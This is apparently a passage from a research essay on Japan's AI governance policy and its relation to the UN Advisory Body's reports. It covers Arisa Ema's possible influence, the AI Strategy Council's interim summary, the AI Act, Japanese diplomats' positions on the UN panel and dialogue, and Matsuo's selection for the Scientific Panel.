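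Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2025) promised participants in the November event practical advice on gathering information inside an organisation, getting departments to agree and running governance meetings. Speakers from eight companies described their experience. The organisers presented voluntary reporting as a way for companies to improve their governance and earn trust abroad without legally binding rules.

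By December 2025, 24 organisations in eight countries had published reports, according to Tokyo College's *AI ガバナンスと透明性レポートの実践に向けて* (2026), the organisers' account of the event. They included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and more of the companies came from Japan than from any other country. The organisers thought it no exaggeration to say that Japan was leading the world in disclosure about AI governance. That is a generous reading, because the number is small and measures only how many companies were willing to report, not how much they revealed.

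The framework offers a modest form of the interoperability Ema had argued for, since customers in different countries can read reports on the same topics, though the countries' laws can still conflict. It is unclear how well reporting suits the small companies she had worried about. Most of the speakers in November came from large companies, such as NTT, SoftBank and Fujitsu. A handbook and worksheet should at least make reporting easier for other companies.

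### Comparing Ema's views with the UN reports

Ema's working paper and the UN reports have much in common. Like Ema, the Advisory Body's members wanted interoperable rules. They complained that much of the world had no part in the debate, and in their final report they named implementation as one of three gaps in global governance, which is roughly the first problem she raised.

But others held these views too. Guterres had complained about the absence of developing countries in 2020. Ema noted that the United States and the European Union had agreed in December 2022 to cooperate on shared AI terms and risk-management tools. Her argument about the cost of inconsistent rules also matches what small firms in developing countries had told the members.

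Smaller details are also weak evidence of Ema's influence. In the first paragraph of the United Nations interim report, the members suggested that developed countries with ageing populations could use AI to relieve labour shortages. That description fits Japan, but it also fits Germany, Italy and South Korea, each of which had a national on the body. The members' list of ten cross-cutting issues includes "culture" and "gender", which both matter to Ema. They would have mattered to many of her colleagues too, and the terms of reference already required a balance of men and women. The share of women on the body was far higher than on the Japanese committee she had criticised, but that was due to the UN officials who selected the members.

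Some of Ema's ideas had no obvious influence on the body's work. Neither the seven functions nor the seven recommendations include the conflict between permanent beta and safety culture, or her proposal to classify the division of work between people and machines field by field. There is also some tension over whether rules should be binding, because Ema had called non-binding tools one solution, whereas the members called for binding norms in the interim report. She may well have thought both were necessary, or she may have disagreed with her colleagues.

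The annexes do not show what part Ema played. The final report names the members but gives roles for only four of them, the two co-chairs and the two co-rapporteurs, Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake. The lists of consultations and "deep dives" give topics and dates but not participants. The working groups met more than 40 times, according to the United Nations slides, which do not record who attended or what anyone proposed. Ema's interests would have suited the groups on interoperability or on norms and values, but without membership lists that is a guess.

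No passage in either report can therefore be traced to Ema. She may have contributed a lot or a little in those meetings. Even in her own account of the G7 proposals, a much smaller project that she took part in, she does not say who added "as far as possible".

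## How Japan received the reports

Ema and Kitano were well placed to bring the final report into Japanese policy because both still sat on the AI Strategy Council in the winter of 2024–25, when it advised the government on the country's first AI law. But the council's advice did not mention the Advisory Body, and neither did Japanese diplomats' statements on the new UN panel and dialogue. Japan's response to the report can be seen mainly in its positions on those two institutions, which match the report's first two recommendations. The evidence is mostly official, so it is a poor guide to what Japanese journalists, scholars or campaigners thought of the report.

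### The interim summary of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, less than five months after the final report came out, the council and a study group under it completed an interim summary on AI legislation, *中間とりまとめ* (2025). They had heard from 15 researchers, companies and other bodies. They recommended a light law, with a stronger central body to steer AI policy, government guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, and a legal basis for asking companies for information and investigating serious incidents. Otherwise Japan would rely on existing laws and companies' own efforts.

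The members began their passage on international cooperation with the Hiroshima AI Process. They argued that international governance would set the direction of AI development, so leading the discussion was in Japan's national interest. They wanted the government to keep doing so on the basis of the Hiroshima process. A single sentence then covered both the scientific panel and dialogue planned in the UN's Global Digital Compact and the Council of Europe's AI convention. The members gave more space to the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. They did not mention the Advisory Body or *Governing AI for Humanity* anywhere in the text.

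The council's members must have known about the report, since two of them had helped to produce it. Its status more likely explains the omission. The passage covers texts that governments had adopted and organisations they had joined, and it ends by asking the government to respect what such frameworks had agreed or recognised. The Compact fits that description, but the report was advice from 39 people serving in a personal capacity, so it did not qualify, whatever the council thought of it.

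The council and the Advisory Body still agreed on some points. Interoperability was one of the study group's four basic principles, though the reasons it gave were mostly national. Japanese companies could enter foreign markets more easily, and people in Japan could use AI services from around the world. The members also drew up a table of AI risks and the Japanese laws that applied to each. The only risk they listed without a law was that people might lose control of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a person. The Advisory Body had named uncontrollable AI as a possible reason to set up an international agency later, but the council proposed no specific measure for that risk.

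### What the council members discussed

Members had discussed a draft with the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, on 26 December 2024. The official minutes, the Cabinet Office of Japan's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not name the members who spoke. One member said that Japan had done much to bring about the OECD's AI principles but Japanese companies did not seem to follow them. Under those principles, someone harmed by an AI system's decision should get an explanation and a chance to challenge the decision. The member doubted that Japanese recruiters offered either. Ishiba promised guidelines in line with the Hiroshima process and said that Japan would present its system to the world as a model.

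Another member complained that the AI debate took place in English and that the Japanese translations were often unclear. The United Nations published the final report in its six official languages, which do not include Japanese. This may have deterred some readers in Japan, but it hardly explains why a council that included Ema and Kitano omitted it.

The government then invited public comments on the draft and received 4,557. The Cabinet Office's results of the consultation (2025) list 38 organisations among the respondents, including associations of newspaper publishers, record companies and consumer advisers. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the next meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), organisations mostly asked for consistency with rules abroad and for surveys and certification that were not excessive.

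At that meeting, on 4 February, one member supported the interim summary on behalf of the business community and hoped that Japan would lead global rule-making. This was probably Miho Naganuma of NEC, who held a post at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. This support was for the government's plan, so it is not evidence of how business saw the UN report. Another member warned against losing international presence.

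Neither set of minutes mentions the UN. But both summarize half-hour meetings on a domestic law, and Ema attended both meetings, so she or others may have raised the report in preparatory work that the minutes do not cover.

### The AI Act and the basic plans

The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the AI Act on 28 May 2025. *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), a set of Cabinet Office slides, summarises the law's international provisions. One of the law's basic principles is that Japan should play a leading role in international cooperation. The government is also to help draw up international norms and issue guidelines that follow them. These provisions leave room for work at the UN, though the slides do not single out any forum.

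The government's 2025 innovation strategy was more specific. Slides published by the Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) list two international priorities from it: building on the results of the Hiroshima process, and working more closely with developing countries through the Global Partnership on AI and other channels.

On 23 December 2025, the cabinet adopted its first plan under the Act, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). It described international governance as essential because AI operates across borders, and said that Japan would lead in developing it. *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), a second plan drafted in mid-2026, again put the Hiroshima process first but also promised active involvement in discussions at the UN and other multilateral forums.

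The draft ends its governance chapter with a list of tasks for named ministries. The international tasks include working with the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, standards bodies and foreign AI safety institutes, and hosting an AI summit in Japan. None of the tasks on the list mentions the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue. Officials were therefore more precise about what Japan would do through its own initiatives than at the UN.

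### Why Japan put the Hiroshima process first

Japan started the Hiroshima process and chaired the negotiations, whereas at the UN it is one of 193 member states. Japan gets part of the credit for a successful G7 code, and the interim summary openly discusses the national interest in leading. Officials could also use the process at home by building guidelines on its principles and pointing companies to its code and reporting framework. Most of the UN report, by contrast, concerned institutions that did not yet exist.

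The Hiroshima process also outlasted Japan's G7 presidency. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, records in *Hiroshima AI Process* that the Italian, Canadian and French presidencies each reaffirmed and extended it. Japanese officials had little reason to let newer proposals displace a process their partners still supported.

Most countries, however, had no part in writing the rules of the G7's Hiroshima process. Japan tried to make up for this weakness with the Friends Group, launched in May 2024 for countries that endorse the spirit of the process. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had 55 by December, according to a statement in the Cabinet Office of Japan minutes. Indonesia and Egypt joined in the autumn of 2025, and the foreign ministry gave a total of 58 that November, according to the minutes of the government's AI expert panel (2025).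 By the time of the Global Dialogue, Japan put the number at about 70.

The Advisory Body left the Friends Group out of its count of AI initiatives, so some of the 118 countries that belonged to none may have had a loose connection to the Hiroshima process. But countries that join the group endorse rules that the G7 wrote in 2023, so membership only partly addresses the UN's complaint, quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*, that most people could face the risks of AI "without their having any say".

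Japan also helps countries outside the G7. It trains foreign officials, using the Hiroshima process as material, and in 2025 it announced support for training 30,000 AI professionals in Africa. The Advisory Body had similar aims for its capacity network and global fund but wanted the UN to coordinate the work. By running its own programs, Japan can choose its partners and present its own approach to them.

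Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* reports a warning from Taira (evidently Masaaki Taira, the digital minister at the time of both council meetings) that if only the West tightened its rules, the result would be imbalance rather than safety. He wanted international governance modelled on how the world manages nuclear weapons, with China taking part. The Advisory Body had been more doubtful about the nuclear comparison, but Taira's argument supports its case for a universal forum better than it supports relying on the G7.

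### Japan's position on the panel and the dialogue

UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to the panel and the dialogue, in the same month the final report came out. The final report was too late to have influenced those commitments much, but the interim report and the advisory body members' consultations could have influenced them.

Tomohiro Mikanagi, Japan's deputy permanent representative to the UN, set out Japan's position on 17 January 2025, at a consultation on how to carry out these commitments. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador MIKANAGI Tomohiro* (2025), he called the panel and the dialogue among the Compact's most important commitments. He wanted states to settle the terms of both bodies by consensus, and promised to look for ways the Compact and the Hiroshima process could reinforce each other.

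Mikanagi did not mention the Advisory Body, but took positions on matters it had covered. Its members wanted panellists to serve as individuals, while Mikanagi wanted them to be independent of both governments and the UN Secretariat, a somewhat stricter condition. Japan and the Advisory Body differed more on the dialogue. The Advisory Body wanted it held alongside UN meetings, with separate parts for governments and other groups. Mikanagi preferred the margins of an existing forum such as the Internet Governance Forum, where these groups take part together, and asked for a two-way exchange that respected their expertise.

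Mikanagi's response to the Compact is the closest thing to a Japanese assessment of the report's proposals, though Mikanagi may not have had the report in mind. Japan supported a panel and a dialogue, but wanted the panel to have some independence from the Secretariat and non-governmental groups to have a larger role in the dialogue.

Japanese diplomats do sometimes welcome UN expert reports by name. In June 2025, Shimizu (2025), in *Interactive Dialogue with Working Group on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises*, thanked a UN working group in Geneva and "particularly" welcomed its report on AI. But Shimizu was addressing that working group, so thanks were to be expected. Mikanagi, by contrast, was speaking at a negotiation that had already turned to the Compact.

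In August 2025 the General Assembly approved the resolution that created both bodies, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The resolution covers only the first two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations. Those two were among the easiest for governments to accept, since neither body can bind a state or a company.

The Global Dialogue formally launched in New York on 25 September. Takeshi Akahori, a senior deputy foreign minister, said in Japan's statement at the launch that it had engaged "proactively and constructively" in negotiating the resolution and would take an active part in the dialogue. He welcomed the presence of non-governmental groups, in keeping with Mikanagi's position. On the same day, Akahori (2025), in *Statement by Mr. AKAHORI Takeshi*, told the Security Council that the world needed an appropriate structure for governing AI, and again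 pointed to Japan's leading role in the Hiroshima process.

The UN scheduled the first Global Dialogue for July 2026. Yohei Onishi, a parliamentary vice-minister, spoke for Japan in the segment for governments. His account of Japan's work, in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, began with the Hiroshima process and the growth of the Friends Group. He called the dialogue "an excellent opportunity to create synergies" among such efforts and announced that Japan wanted to host the AI Summit as soon as possible. Japan thus used the new forum partly to win support for its older project. This is compatible with the Advisory Body's aim of connecting existing initiatives rather than replacing them. The separate segment for governments is also closer to the format the Advisory Body had proposed than to the one Mikanagi had asked for.

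### Matsuo, Ema and the expert panel

The Scientific Panel gave Japan a new connection to the UN's work on AI. On 4 February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 experts for the panel from more than 2,600 applicants. The Advisory Body had suggested 30 to 50 members. Among the 40 was Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo. Jiji Press led its report, *University of Tokyo's Matsuo Recommended for U.N. Panel on AI*, with his selection and expected the General Assembly to approve the list soon. The panel was issuing warnings by July.

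Matsuo was also the most prominent outside adviser on Japan's AI policy. He chaired the AI Strategy Council and then the expert panel that advises on the basic plans. In December 2024 he told ministers that Japan had so far made the best possible moves at the fastest possible speed. He still chaired the expert panel in April 2026, two months after Guterres put his name forward. Matsuo is an academic, not an official, so Japan could reasonably argue that he met Mikanagi's condition of independence from governments. A stricter reading of the condition would exclude someone who leads the discussion of his own government's AI strategy.

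All eight members of the AI Strategy Council, including Ema and Kitano, sit on the 16-member expert panel. Ema took part in the April meeting online, according to its minutes (2026). Unlike the council's minutes, the panel's identify speakers by name. They record Ema citing the Hiroshima process as a basis for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and again in April, with no reference to the UN or to the report she had helped to write.
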